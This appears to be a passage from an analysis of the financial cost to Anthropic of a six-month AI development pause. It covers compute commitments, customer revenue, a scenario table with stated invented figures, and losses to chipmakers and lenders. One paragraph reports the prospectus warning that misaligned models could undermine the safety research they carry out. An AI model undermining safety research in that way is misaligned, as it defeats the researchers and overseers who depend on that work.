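Anthropic probably has more cash now. On 20 November, it announced that its offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to $93.5 billion. This exceeds the $81 billion in news reports because the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra shares. Existing stockholders were due to sell some of the shares, so not all the money went to the company, but Anthropic also sold shares privately at the same time.

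Anthropic cannot easily cancel most of its computing commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft, and that it owes much of this however little computing it uses. But either side can end its $1.25 billion-a-month contract for SpaceX's data centres with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. That clause would save Anthropic money in a pause, but it also lets Musk, a competitor, take the computing away.

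Customers' commitments to Anthropic are far smaller than its own. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. The company writes in the prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei has said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it could still pay if demand were weak. A six-month pause might look much like that scenario, but the company has not published its calculations.

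The prospectus gives investors little reason to expect Anthropic to pause alone for long. Mowshowitz thinks the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but treats the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do. A pause could also interrupt its work on using AI to improve AI, which is the core of its business plan.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they increasingly carry out. Anthropic also writes that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders would then bear the loss, which is a financial argument for a pause that forecasts of lost sales leave out.

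### What six months would cost

This example uses Anthropic's published figures where they exist and invented ones elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Suppose that without a pause, revenue would grow by only 20% a quarter, and that during a pause, existing customers would keep finding new uses for the models they have, so their spending would grow by 10% a quarter.

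If Anthropic's rivals all pause too, its customers have no better alternative. Suppose instead that Anthropic pauses alone and loses 10% of its business to rivals in the first quarter and 25% by the second. Suppose also that growth returns to 20% a quarter after six months in both cases, but the lost customers stay away for the following year.

| | All companies pause | Anthropic pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
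| Computing bills during the six months | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| Sales during the six months | $39 billion | $32 billion |
| Sales lost over 18 months because its models stopped improving | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Sales lost over 18 months to rivals | None | $40 billion |
| Total lost sales | $30 billion | $70 billion |

The computing bills for six months are half of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the first year. Anthropic would have to pay them with or without a pause, so adding them to the lost sales would exaggerate the damage, but it still needs the cash to pay them. If it pauses alone, its sales over the six months would fall about $3.5 billion short of the bills, before salaries and other costs. It has $131 billion in the bank and could easily cover that shortfall.

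A company that paused could still use its chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. During a pause, it could move some of the research chips to safety work or use them to serve customers more cheaply. It might also try to rent them out, but the most likely renters would be rivals that were still training models.

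The $2.4 billion was about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in that half. If that ratio held, each dollar of lost sales would cost the company about 85 cents, because it would save about 15 cents on computing to serve customers. The total loss would be about $26 billion if everyone paused and $60 billion if Anthropic paused alone.

The lone pause is so expensive largely because customers who leave don't come back. If they all returned as soon as it ended, total lost sales would drop from $70 billion to about $37 billion. If half of all customers left for good, instead of a quarter, the total would be about $108 billion. Rivals might not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to switch, at least at first, which would limit the loss. The loss could be far larger if a rival released a much better model during the six months.

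Shareholders would probably care more about Anthropic's position after a pause than about one or two years of sales. In the example, a pause by everyone leaves revenue at the end of the six months 16% lower than it would have been with no pause, and a pause by Anthropic alone leaves it 37% lower. At its 30 November share price, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, or 21 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept the same ratio of market value to expected revenue, its market value would be about $230 billion lower under a common pause and $530 billion lower under a lone one.

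Those are upper-end figures if the gap later closes. At 20% growth a quarter, Anthropic would need only about three months to make up what it lost in the common pause, and investors might treat that as a delay. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wants to see cash flow that isn't spent on the next generation of computing. A common pause could even ease that worry, because developers could keep more of what they earned if their contracts let them stop buying chips.

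A long pause would be harder to finance because Anthropic's bills rise, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If the company paused alone and its sales stayed where they were after six months, it would take in about $61 billion a year. Its $131 billion would then cover the shortfall for a little over two years, even if it lost no more customers and paid no salaries. In a common pause, sales would exceed the bills within about a year if they kept growing at 10% a quarter. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for six months, but it might not be able to afford pausing alone for several years unless suppliers agreed to renegotiate.

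### Who would lose even if everyone stopped

Chipmakers have the most to lose from a common pause, because their sales depend on developers and hyperscalers continuing to expand. Customers would still want chips to run existing models, but if Luria is right that the hyperscalers would all stop building at once, many orders would disappear. A pause that also restricted new chips, as a long agreement with China might have to, would hurt chipmakers much more. They would probably lobby against it and ask for an exemption for chips that only run models.

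Firms that rent out AI computing are exposed too, particularly smaller ones such as CoreWeave that have built their business around AI demand. The hyperscalers would save on construction, but Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are counting on Anthropic's payments, and fixed contracts protect them only while Anthropic can pay.

Lenders are also exposed to a pause. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a proposed debt deal of about $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A separate company would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders would hold $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The chip designer Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' resale value for the safer notes.

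As long as Anthropic pays its rent, a pause need not cost these lenders anything. If it stopped paying, they would have to sell or lease the chips to someone else while no developer was allowed to train a larger model. Suppose the chips brought in only half of their original $36 billion, and the lenders were repaid in the order A1, A2, B. The A1 holders would recover everything, the A2 holders would recover $12 billion of their $25 billion, and the B holders would get nothing. Broadcom would have to make up some of the difference, which gives it a reason to oppose a pause besides lost chip sales.

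Tangermann notes that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress early in 2027, and some of them may welcome a pause that reduces construction. But the companies that would lose money from a pause are concentrated in a few countries, whose governments may oppose it. On 14 September South Korea's main share index fell 3.3%, largely because of Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips. Inspectors tracking new chips would need records from those two companies, from TSMC in Taiwan and from ASML in the Netherlands. A pause agreed only between the United States and China would therefore depend on help from countries that stand to lose a lot of money from it.
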